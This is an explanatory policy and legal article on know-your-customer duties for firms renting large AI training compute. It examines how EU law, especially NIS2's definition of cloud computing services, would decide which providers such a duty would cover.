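# Know-your-customer duties for providers of large AI training compute, and how EU definitions of cloud services decide who is covered

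## What is a know-your-customer duty for computing power, and why is it proposed for large AI training?

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty legally requires a business or other organization to establish and verify who a customer is, and often who owns it, before or while serving it. Banks have had such duties for decades to combat money laundering. Since 2023, researchers, Microsoft and the US government have argued for similar duties for compute providers, meaning firms or public bodies that let others use their computing hardware. In researchers' most detailed proposal, full checks would apply only to customers who use enough hardware to train the most capable AI models, so someone renting one machine to host a website would be unaffected.

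The United States now has a partial rule. In November 2026 it issued regulations with a "know your customer" component, according to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day. Suppliers of advanced chips must ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres come from China or other restricted countries. In the European Union, whom any such duty covers would depend heavily on what the law counts as a cloud computing service.

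### Training runs and the hardware behind them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network of numerical parameters, feeds it a very large dataset, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Refining a finished model and running it for users (inference) also use computing power, but the initial training needs an especially large amount for a single model.

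One chip cannot train a large model in any useful time. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, to train its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a paper on hardware faults. A single H100 would need more than 2,000 years to do the work that 16,000 can do in 54 days. The model is also too large for one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, its parameters fill about 810 gigabytes, and even the newer Nvidia B200 holds 192. So developers split both the model and the data across chips, which have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run.

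The links between chips therefore matter about as much as their number. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a fairly modest production cluster of 63 servers with eight B200 chips each, 504 chips in all, with three servers held in reserve. The links inside a server run at 1.8 terabytes per second, and a dedicated network connects each server to the others at 3.2 terabits (0.4 terabytes) per second. The same 504 chips would be much worse for training if they were connected over the ordinary internet. The need for fast links makes large training conspicuous, because the customer has to ask for an unusual configuration as well as a lot of chips.

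### Why developers rent, and what they rent

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, own almost none of this hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The data centres that OpenAI uses drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and its reported cloud bill for 2025 was about $16 billion. To build that much capacity itself, OpenAI would have had to pay for sites, power and chips up front. The large cloud firms already had all three and could spread the cost over many customers.

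"Renting" covers quite different arrangements, though, and the differences become important once a law has to describe them.

| Form of supply | What the customer gets | Who owns the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual machine | A software-defined share of a server, often billed by the hour | Provider |
| Bare metal | Whole physical servers, without a virtualisation layer | Provider |
| Reserved cluster | A block of accelerators for a fixed period, under a negotiated contract | Provider |
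| Colocation | Space, power and cooling for the customer's own hardware | Customer |
| Owned data centre | The whole facility | The developer or its parent company |

The forms overlap, since a reserved cluster may well consist of bare-metal servers. US proposals use the term infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting processing, storage or networks on which the customer runs software it chooses. The term fits the first three rows best.

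Frontier developers mostly rent computing power in large blocks or on long contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents mainly through long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held roughly 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

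A company can also fit more than one row. Meta owns most of its chips but signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, and Google uses its own data centres and also rents space in them to others. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. If Anthropic put those chips in someone else's building, the owner would be a landlord supplying power and cooling, and might know little about the computation inside.

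### The banking model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its design on US banking law. A bank first collects the customer's name, address and an official identification number, then verifies them, typically against documents or registries. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The US definition the paper cites covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 percent of the ownership interests. The bank then monitors the account for as long as the relationship lasts and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Customers who look riskier get closer scrutiny, which can include an intelligence report on the people behind the company.

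KYC has a mixed record in finance, according to the history that Egan and Heim give. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system for pausing AI development, nonetheless presents KYC for computing as a natural extension of its success in finance. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers broke larger sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Shell companies continued to hide their owners. Compliance with financial-crime rules cost institutions worldwide an estimated $274 billion in 2022, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

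The model still has some use, but its weaknesses suggest that a duty achieves little without enforcement and that any public threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it.

Egan and Heim propose that computing providers follow the same steps before a customer's total use crosses a set amount of computation. The provider would collect company papers and the names of directors and beneficial owners, ask for a general statement of purpose, and then monitor how much computation the customer uses. It would report customers who match a profile the government has defined as high-risk, for instance because they appear on a US restricted-party list. It is harder to decide where to set the threshold and to judge how reliable the identity checks would be.

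### Why compute providers?

Two worries drive the proposals, one about export controls and one about safety. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that by the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on those chips in other countries. The safety worry applies at home as much as abroad. Egan and Heim think dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, are most likely to emerge in models trained with the most computation, and governments learn about those models largely from their developers. Egan and Heim concede that the scheme would miss smaller specialised models, including some that already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

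The first argument for placing a duty on compute providers, rather than on developers alone, is timing. A developer has to order the cluster before it can train the model, and the contract often states the total amount of computing power. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, so a provider would have had months to ask questions. As data centers grow, a model of the same size takes less time to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. One such run would now occupy about one twenty-third of the site for a month, so the order would stand out much less than it did in 2022.

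There are also few large providers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A regulator can deal with five companies far more easily than with every AI developer. But not all of this computing power is for rent, since Meta keeps most of its chips for itself. The remaining 29 percent comes to nearly six million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's rough total of 20 million sold by then. That is more than three times what OpenAI was using, though not all of it is for rent and some may not be running yet. A customer turned away by the big firms would look there first, so a duty on the five largest companies alone would leave a substantial gap.

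The third advantage is control. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, compared selling chips with renting them out. A seller controls where the chips first go but very little after that, while a provider that rents them out can meter each customer's use and stop it at any stage. This seems technically right, but cutting off a customer is commercially harder when that customer occupies an entire campus under a long contract, because the provider would lose its income from the site.

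Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, turned these advantages into four roles, and the roles differ a good deal in how feasible they are:

- As a **securer**, the provider protects models and data from theft. The authors judged existing measures adequate against opportunistic attackers and inadequate against well-resourced ones such as state-backed hackers.
- As a **record keeper**, it retains information on customers and their use. Providers already do much of this for billing, so the authors rated it highly feasible.
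- As a **verifier**, it actively checks who the customer is and whether the computation matches what the customer declared. They thought this likely feasible for identity and for broad types of computation, but not for details such as the training data, which the provider cannot check without looking at confidential code or data.
- As an **enforcer**, it limits or ends access. Closing an account is routine. Blocking one particular model is currently out of reach, again because the provider would have to look inside.

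In the strict sense, a know-your-customer (KYC) duty covers record keeping and verifying customers' identities. Much of the disagreement about it concerns verifying things other than identity.

### Hardware use and purpose

Critics object that a provider can see what its hardware is doing but not why. Egan and Heim accept much of this. A provider can ask customers to state their purpose but may struggle to check the answer, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to prevent them from reading the customer's data. Training a new model and serving an existing one to millions of users can both keep thousands of chips busy.

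Heim and colleagues reply that a provider can often tell types of computation apart without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, tens of thousands of accelerators work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in characteristic patterns, and have little contact with the internet. Commercial providers indicated in six interviews that they often measure this kind of activity already. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator workloads provide some experimental support, having distinguished ten kinds of AI model architecture with 95 percent accuracy.

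That result is limited evidence that such classification would work in practice. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled workloads themselves, on a few hardware configurations, and that a 5 percent error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. None of the customers was trying to hide. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Even a perfect classifier would identify only that a large training run was taking place, not whether the model was for drug discovery or for designing toxins.

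A provider can identify a customer without knowing what the computing power is for. From its billing records, it can estimate the total computation the customer has used, which is an upper limit on any single training run the customer has done with that provider. If the provider has also verified the customer's name, the authorities know whom to ask about the work. This is less effective when a customer splits the work among providers, because each sees only its own share. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that audits of customers' computing use would probably need a platform on which providers share information.

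Another objection is that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy rules, a view that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes to a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Heim and colleagues answer that customers at this scale are companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals. That answer works reasonably well for usage data, but not for beneficial owners, who are individuals by definition and whose birth dates and home addresses Egan and Heim would have providers collect.

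### Whom the duty would bind

A know-your-customer duty applies only to the firms its definition covers. Heim and colleagues chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud" because they associate "cloud" with a particular business model. They also wanted to include companies such as Meta that supply computing power mainly to themselves. Otherwise an AI company could avoid the duty by labelling its use internal.

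Legislators tend to start from existing categories. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines a cloud computing service partly by on-demand administration, which a recital (an explanatory statement before the articles) describes as customers provisioning capacity themselves, without human interaction by the provider. Renting a virtual machine with a credit card easily fits that description, but it is much less clear that a negotiated lease of an entire data centre does. Some of the largest AI developers get computing power through such leases.

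## Does EU law already require cloud providers to know who their customers are?

No EU law in force requires cloud providers in general to establish and verify who their customers are. Several laws require identity or background checks in this market, but mostly of the provider or its suppliers. Sanctions law comes closest to requiring a customer check. It bans the sale of some computing services to Russian customers, which gives a provider a strong reason to find out who is buying, but it doesn't prescribe how. The EU's anti-money-laundering rules list the kinds of business that must identify their customers, such as banks and crypto-asset firms, and cloud providers are not among them.

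### NIS2 protects the service

The *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) is the main EU law on the security of cloud providers. Because it is a directive, each member state has to write its duties into national law. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies, which have to manage security risks, report serious incidents and register with the authorities.

Article 21 sets out ten kinds of risk-management measure that a provider must take at a minimum, including backups, incident handling, encryption and staff security. One requires the provider to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier and the quality of its security practices, but none requires a similar check on customers.

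The directive's definitions make it difficult to read a know-your-customer duty into its general duty to analyse risks. It defines a risk as the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident, and an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If a customer rents 10,000 accelerators and trains a model that can help design a toxin, there is no incident as long as the cluster keeps running and no data leaks. There would be an incident if the customer broke out of its rented servers and read another customer's files. A provider could therefore reasonably vet customers as a precaution against break-ins, and Article 21 would allow it, but this would be the provider's own security decision and would have little to do with what customers train.

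Two of the ten measures, access control and multi-factor authentication, check whether the person logging in is the account's rightful user. They do not verify the customer's real identity, so a company that opened its account under a false name would still pass.

Under the directive, a provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents count as significant for cloud providers, data centres and several other digital businesses. It took effect on 7 November 2024, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's note *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*.

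In this regulation, customers matter only for counting how many users an incident affects. Under the European Commission's (2024) thresholds, a cloud provider must report a complete outage of more than 30 minutes. It must also report limited availability that lasts more than an hour and affects more than 5 percent of the service's EU users or more than one million of them, whichever number is smaller. For example, if a GPU provider has ten European customers with about the same number of users each, and one of them loses part of its capacity for two hours, the provider must report it because about 10 percent of users are affected. The provider would not have to report that the same customer had spent three months training a dangerous model.

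If the provider can't work out how many users an incident affected, it may estimate the maximum possible number. It must also report successful and apparently malicious access to its systems that could severely disrupt operations. This applies only to unauthorised access, and a customer with a valid contract is authorised, whatever it intends to do with the chips.

The regulation also has a long technical annex on security measures. The directive gave the Commission power only to spell out the measures already in Article 21, so the Commission could not have used the annex to create a separate duty to vet customers.

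The registration duty covers information about the providers themselves, not their customers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, keeps a registry of cloud providers, data centre providers and similar firms, which lists their names, addresses, contact details and the countries they serve. Providers had to submit this information by January 2025. The registry would be useful for a future know-your-customer duty, because a regulator would already have a list of firms to supervise. But a firm outside the directive's categories has no reason to be on it.

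National authorities can inspect the largest providers, order audits and request documents. They must state the purpose of each request, and the documents must be necessary for supervising compliance with the directive. An authority investigating a breach might well need some customer records. But it would struggle to justify asking for the name of everyone renting a large cluster, because the directive has no rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

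A member state might be able to add such a rule by itself, because Article 5 allows national rules that ensure "a higher level of cybersecurity", as long as they are consistent with other EU law. A government could argue that customer checks make it harder for criminals to rent servers for attacks. That argument is weaker for a duty aimed at AI training, which need not involve a cyberattack. A national rule might also miss some providers, because under the directive a cloud provider answers to the member state of its main EU establishment, normally the one where it takes most of its decisions about cybersecurity risks. A duty that only Germany added would probably not cover a provider that makes those decisions in Ireland, even if it sold to German customers.

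### Domain registrars have to check, cloud providers don't

Article 28 of the same EU directive does contain a customer-identification duty, but for the domain-name industry. It covers the registries that run top-level domains such as .de and the companies that register names under them, including resellers and services that register names on someone else's behalf. It applies to firms of any size.

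These companies must collect each registrant's name, email address and telephone number, and keep the information accurate and complete. They must also have verification procedures and publish them. If someone with a legitimate interest makes a lawful and well-founded request for a registrant's data, the company must reply within 72 hours.

Under NIS2, a person who registers a domain name for a few euros a year has to supply contact details, and the registrar must have procedures to verify them. NIS2 sets no such requirement for a company that rents thousands of accelerators. Lawmakers covered both industries in the same 2022 directive but wrote this duty only for domain registration, which makes it hard to argue that Article 21 implies the same duty for cloud providers.

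Article 28 would be a fairly weak model for large AI training, though. It doesn't require customers to provide identity documents, name their owners or state their purpose, and the companies design their own verification procedures. A shell company with a working phone number could probably satisfy many of these procedures. Egan and Heim's proposal would demand much more from a much smaller group of customers.

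### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The AI Act regulates some of the models that worry supporters of a know-your-customer duty, but it puts the duties on the model's provider. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A data centre's owner is not a provider in this sense unless it also supplies the model, as Google does.

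The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A model provider that rents this infrastructure will need some cooperation on security from the compute provider, but has to obtain it by contract.

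According to a recital to the Act, notification can come before training ends because developers have to allocate computing power in advance and can therefore tell whether a model will exceed the compute threshold. The compute provider often has much the same information, because it signed the contract for the cluster, but the Act doesn't require it to pass this on. The system therefore works reasonably well for a developer that intends to sell its model openly in Europe, but much less well for one that fails to notify, or that trains in a European data centre and never puts the model on the EU market. A know-your-customer duty would mainly add information about these last two kinds of developer.

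The 2026 amendments don't seem to have changed this. The National Law Review's July 2026 summary, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that they postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Neither change gives compute providers a role in identifying who trains a model.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, has a real know-your-customer rule. Article 30 applies to online marketplaces where consumers can buy from traders. Before a trader can sell there, the marketplace must obtain:

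- its name, address, telephone number and email address
- a copy of an identity document or an electronic identification
- its payment account details
- its entry in a trade register, if it has one
- a commitment to offer only products and services that comply with EU law

The marketplace must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable and complete, for instance against official databases. If a trader does not correct wrong or missing information, the marketplace must suspend that trader.

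This rule is much closer to what a bank does than the domain-name rule is, but it identifies the sellers. A website where consumers rent spare GPUs from many different owners might have to check the owners, unless the website is small enough to be exempt, but it would not have to check the people renting the GPUs. The rule doesn't apply to a cloud company that rents out its own hardware, because that company isn't running a marketplace of this kind.

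Other parts of the Digital Services Act apply to many cloud companies, since the Act treats storing customers' data as hosting. Authorities can order a hosting company to hand over information about a particular user, but only information the company has already collected to provide its service. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store. A duty to verify names and count chip-hours could coexist with that rule, because it wouldn't require companies to read customers' files. A duty to inspect customers' code for signs of a dangerous training run would be much harder to reconcile with the Act.

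### Sanctions and export controls

Regulation 833/2014 contains most of the EU's trade restrictions on Russia. In October 2025, the EU adopted its nineteenth package of amendments since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which extended the regulation's ban on services to cover AI services and high-performance computing. Providers may not supply these services, directly or indirectly (for example, through an intermediary), to the Russian government or to companies and other bodies established in Russia.

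Unlike the proposed know-your-customer duties, the ban applies whether or not the customer is training a frontier model. It depends mainly on where the customer is established, so a Moscow company that wants a GPU cluster for weather forecasts is covered just as a military supplier is, unless an exception applies or a national authority grants permission.

To comply, a provider has to know at least where its customers are established, which in practice is a partial know-your-customer duty. Banking law requires specific checks, so a bank can break it by skipping one on an innocent customer. Sanctions law instead prohibits a result, so a provider that checks nobody has not broken the ban on services if it happens to serve no Russian customers.

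The liability rule gives providers an incentive to check their customers. It protects companies that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching the regulation. A provider that accepted a large order without asking where the customer was based would have trouble relying on this defence, while one that checked a company register and found nothing suspicious would be in a much better position. A court or regulator is likely to expect more checks for larger orders, so the rule probably leads to more checking for large clusters than for single servers, even though it has no computing threshold.

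Asset freezes give providers another reason to know who their customers are. Under separate EU regulations, nobody may make funds or "economic resources" available, directly or indirectly, to the people and organisations on the EU's sanctions lists, which include people and companies outside Russia. Computing time has a market value and a customer may be able to resell it, so a cautious provider would probably treat it as an economic resource. The ban can also cover a company that a listed person owns or controls, so besides checking the customer's name against the lists, the provider needs some information about who owns or controls the customer.

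Even together, these rules don't require providers to examine most customers. For example, a provider may lawfully serve a new Dubai company with Russian owners, because the company is not established in Russia, as long as no owner is on a sanctions list and nobody in Russia receives the service. To find out who really uses the cluster, the provider would have to check ownership and usage, and the sanctions rules encourage such checks but don't spell them out. Chinese companies are the main concern of US policy, but the EU has no comparable ban on renting computing power to them based on nationality alone.

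EU export controls don't usually apply when a customer outside the EU rents chips that stay inside it, even though the most advanced chips are strategic goods. The Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a place outside the EU, and making it available electronically to someone there, but not letting someone outside the EU use hardware inside it. If a customer in Singapore runs a training job on chips in Frankfurt, for example, the chips are not exported. Heim and Egan saw an advantage in renting because the provider keeps hold of the hardware, but this is also why the rental falls outside the usual export licence requirement.

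There are two exceptions. If the provider also gives the foreign customer access to controlled software or technology, that part of the deal can be an export. The regulation also covers technical assistance related to listed items, which might include engineers helping a customer set up or operate controlled equipment. This assistance can require a licence if the authorities have warned the provider that the equipment may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. A provider that already knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities. Both rules could apply to an unusual cluster contract, but neither requires a provider to identify every foreign customer. The United States moved to license some remote access in November 2026, and the EU has no equivalent.

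### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, aims to build more computing capacity in Europe and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It would be the obvious place for a know-your-customer duty, since it deals with both cloud services and AI, but that is not its purpose. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, and three non-EU companies now hold more than 70 percent. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, partly through faster permits.

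The part of the Cloud and AI Development Act with the most rules for cloud providers sets four "Union assurance levels", which measure how well a service is protected from foreign interference. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the criteria.

| Level | How the provider shows compliance | Foreign control of the provider | Personnel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
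| 1 | Self-assessment | Allowed, with a guarantee about software vulnerabilities | Outsourced support may come from outside the EU |
| 2 | Independent audit | Allowed, with safeguards against interference | In the EU; citizens available if the public body requires them |
| 3 | Independent audit | Barred, except for countries the Commission approves | EU citizens |
| 4 | Independent audit | Barred | EU citizens |

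Public bodies would generally have to use services with at least level 1. They would have to buy level 2, 3 or 4 for activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, policing and energy. A private AI developer could still rent from a provider with no level.

None of the proposal's articles requires a provider to identify or vet its customers, and the assurance criteria cover only the provider, its subcontractors and its software. For the audit, the annexes define "customer" as a public sector body with a contract for the service, so an AI company that rents a training cluster does not count as one.

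The audit includes a thorough check of who owns the provider. Auditors should trace all direct and indirect shareholders "up to the ultimate owners" and find out who can appoint directors or veto decisions. A bank looks for much the same information when it identifies a customer's beneficial owner. EU financial-sector rules also require checks on providers. According to the European Commission's memorandum on the proposal, the Digital Operational Resilience Act makes financial institutions carry out due diligence on the cloud providers they use. European lawmakers have focused much more on whether customers can trust cloud providers than on whether providers should trust their customers.

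The proposal comes closest to a customer check in its rules on public computing power. The EU and member states would have to set aside some of their own capacity for "frontier AI priority projects". The Commission would select these through open calls, and at least three member states would have to take part in each. The authorities would therefore know who was behind a project before it got any computing time. But this process for choosing who receives support places no duty on commercial providers, and a developer can avoid it by paying the market price for computing power.

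One assurance criterion could conflict with foreign know-your-customer rules. To reach level 2, a provider under foreign control must show that its foreign owner can't make it apply another country's sanctions, embargoes or "equivalent legal or administrative measures", unless EU or national law accepts them as legitimate. The same applies to a provider from an approved country at level 3. A US-owned provider might have trouble meeting this criterion if a foreign rule obliged it to cut off a customer. Such conflicts would probably be rare, because the criterion covers services for public bodies and the foreign rules mostly target companies. They would still be a problem for a provider that serves public bodies and companies from the same data centres.

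The Commission's text is still a proposal and is not binding. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on the final wording. Either could propose a customer check before they do. Under the Commission's draft, the law would apply one year after it entered into force.

Article 2(1) of the proposal defines a cloud computing service by reference to Article 6(30) of NIS2, including its "on-demand administration" element. Lawmakers wrote that definition to determine who must secure their servers, and the proposal would also use it to determine which services can obtain an assurance level. If lawmakers added a customer check to the proposal and addressed it to "cloud computing service providers", the check would cover the same firms and have the same gaps.

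Regulators would have to apply the same definition of cloud computing to providers with different incentives. A provider that hopes to sell to governments wants its service to count as cloud computing, because it can't obtain an assurance level otherwise. A provider that faces a costly duty to investigate its customers may prefer to fall outside the definition, and could cite its negotiated contracts and manual approvals as evidence that it does.

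## What makes a service a "cloud computing service" under NIS2?

Article 6(30) of NIS2 defines a cloud computing service as a digital service that enables "on-demand administration and broad remote access". What the customer administers and accesses is a pool of computing resources, in one location or several. The pool is scalable and elastic, and the resources in it are shareable. A provider that rents out GPU virtual machines by the hour easily meets this definition. A provider that leases a whole cluster to one developer for a year may well not meet it, mainly because the cluster's size doesn't change with the developer's needs.

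The article does not explain these terms. Most of the explanations are in recital 33 (*NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 31-40*).

Commentators disagree about whether a service must meet every element of the definition. BvD's *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, which Bernd Schütze wrote for the German association of data protection officers, splits the definition into six mandatory conditions, so on his reading a provider that misses one falls outside it. CMS's *Cloud or classic hosting?*, a law firm's guide for businesses, allows a service with only some of the features to count as cloud. Schütze's view fits Article 6(30) better, since the article joins its elements with "and". CMS's approach makes more sense as a way to judge whether a service meets a borderline element, for instance by looking at how the provider bills.

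### Digital service and broad remote access

NIS2 takes the meaning of "digital service" from Directive 2015/1535, an EU law on technical regulations. The term covers services that providers normally supply for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the recipient's individual request. Access to a cluster probably counts as supplied "at a distance" even if the provider and developer negotiate the contract in person, because the developer uses the chips over a network.

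Bare-metal rental is slightly harder to classify, but it should qualify because the customer sends code and data over a network and gets results back the same way. According to BvD, supplying virtual machines is an electronic service but supplying hardware is not. Schütze relies on an annex to the 2015 directive, but in the annex's examples, such as ticket machines and software on disks, the customer receives a physical object. Colocation should not qualify, because the customer is paying for space, power and cooling.

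The reference to payment could also exclude some public supercomputers. A state-funded centre that gives university researchers free computing time may not offer a service "normally" provided for remuneration, though the case for coverage would be stronger if companies paid to use the same machine. A company that uses its own cluster only for its own models has no customer.

Broad remote access is the easiest element to meet. Under recital 33, the provider must offer its computing capabilities over a network, through mechanisms that suit different devices, from phones to workstations. An engineer who logs in to a cluster from a laptop has this kind of access.

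Some developers would insist on a private line to keep the cluster off the public internet, and the service would probably still qualify. *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), a guide to the US government's definition of cloud computing, allows a private network as long as it reaches every place from which the customer needs access. The guide doesn't bind European courts, but recital 33 refers only to "the network", not the internet.

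### Can a cluster with one customer be elastic?

Under recital 33, computing resources are scalable if the provider allocates them flexibly to handle fluctuations in demand, regardless of where the resources are located. A pool is elastic if the provider supplies and releases resources according to demand, so that the amount available can rise and fall rapidly with the workload. These explanations overlap considerably, but CMS distinguishes the terms by timescale, saying that scalability lets a customer grow over time while elasticity absorbs short peaks.

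Schütze reads the recital's remark about location as permission to use either one data centre or several, which seems right. On that reading, the remark doesn't exclude training clusters, even though their chips need very fast links and a provider can't usefully add a few hundred from another city. A cluster's size doesn't exclude it either.

The length and rigidity of the contract are more of a problem. Suppose a developer leases 500 bare-metal servers for a year at a fixed monthly price. It gets no more servers if its workload doubles, and it still pays for all 500 if it stops training. This is close to what CMS describes as classic hosting, the older business in which customers ordered fixed capacity by the month, quarter or year and paid for it even when they didn't use it.

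The developer can move servers from one experiment to another, which may make the cluster look elastic from the inside. But the developer typically does this with its own scheduling software, and the total number of servers stays the same, as it does when the provider swaps a broken server for a spare.

A regulator could answer that the pool is the provider's whole fleet, and that the 500 servers are the part this customer is using. Simmon's guide supports this. Under the guide, a provider must be able to offer all five "essential" characteristics of cloud computing, including rapid elasticity, but the customer may choose not to use them. On that reading, a customer that commits to 500 servers for a year is still using a cloud service if the provider would have let it add and return servers at short notice.

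This argument works well for a large cloud company that sells the same servers by the hour and by the year, but not for a site that serves one developer, as Project Rainier apparently does for Anthropic. Such a site has no other customers who could release servers for the developer to use, and a major expansion would require another building.

Neither the article nor the recital specifies how fast "rapidly" is. Simmon's worksheet gives five minutes as an example of near-real-time allocation, but it also accepts a slower process with some manual steps if that is fast enough for the customer. A three-week expansion could then be elastic for a developer that plans six months ahead and too slow for one that doesn't. Simmon acknowledges that results under this second option aren't comparable between customers with different requirements. A government department choosing a supplier can tolerate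 that, but it would be awkward in a law, because whether a provider was covered could depend on how soon its customers needed the capacity.

### "Shareable" hardware and private clouds

Recital 33 describes shareable resources as ones that a provider offers to multiple users who share a common access to the service. The provider processes each user's work separately, although "the service is provided from the same electronic equipment". A leased bare-metal cluster looks like the opposite, since developers often choose bare metal to avoid sharing machines.

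Still, the article requires resources to be "shareable", which is weaker than "shared". Simmon interprets NIST's similar requirement, resource pooling, as covering any service that can serve several tenants, however many it actually serves. Most GPU servers easily pass that test, because the provider can wipe them when a lease ends and give them to two new customers.

The word "users" may also help. ISO/IEC 17788, the international cloud computing vocabulary that recital 33 cites, distinguishes a customer from a user. The ITU (2014), the United Nations telecommunications agency, published the identical text as its own standard, and the definitions appear in its collection *Cloud computing*. The customer is the party with the business relationship, while "user" is a separate term that would include the customer's employees. An AI company with 200 researchers on its cluster would then be one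 customer with 200 users. But the recital uses "cloud computing user" for whoever provisions capacity, which is normally the customer, so its drafters probably weren't following this distinction closely.

The recital's treatment of private clouds is better evidence that a service can be "shareable" without having several unrelated customers at once. The recital lists private, community, public and hybrid clouds as deployment models that cloud computing should include. ISO/IEC 17788 defines a private cloud as one that a single customer uses exclusively and whose resources that customer controls. If "shareable" required several unrelated customers, no private cloud could qualify, even though the recital includes them.

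NIST's definition supports the same conclusion. A private cloud serves a single organisation with several internal consumers, such as business units. An outside company may own the cloud and run it on that company's premises, which Simmon calls an outsourced private cloud. A cluster that a provider runs for one AI developer with several research teams fits this description fairly well. Under ISO's definition, there is some doubt about control, because the developer controls the operating system and everything above it, while the provider usually controls the building, the power and much of the network.

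So a cluster with a single customer can still be shareable. But it is a private cloud only if it is also elastic and allows on-demand administration, as all cloud computing must. For the year-long lease of 500 servers, elasticity is a much more serious obstacle than exclusivity.

Recital 33 names "infrastructure as a service" as a service model, but that label does not settle whether a service is a cloud computing service either. Simmon describes infrastructure services as typically software-defined and distinct from the underlying physical equipment. The guide lists "Metal as a Service" among marketing terms, and NIST takes no position on whether any of the services on that list are cloud services.

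A regulator would also have trouble checking these things from outside. Simmon notes that only the provider can confirm whether it pools its resources, because this depends on its internal architecture. A provider that wanted to avoid a know-your-customer duty would therefore hold most of the evidence on whether the duty applied to it.

### Where the self-service element came from

The EU first singled out cloud providers for cybersecurity regulation in the 2016 NIS Directive, which took effect in 2018. According to Walden and Michels's *Getting Critical* (2022), the Commission's 2013 draft listed six kinds of online service, including payment gateways and app stores, and the final text kept three: marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The stated reason was that many businesses relied on these services and might lack alternatives. Walden and Michels, whose project Microsoft helped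 to fund, considered this a very weak basis for regulating all cloud services.

The 2016 directive defined a cloud computing service as a digital service that enabled access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources, with no self-service element. NIS2 kept this wording almost unchanged but added "on-demand administration" and "broad remote access". A provider whose staff handled every order by hand therefore could not argue that it fell outside the old definition because it lacked self-service.

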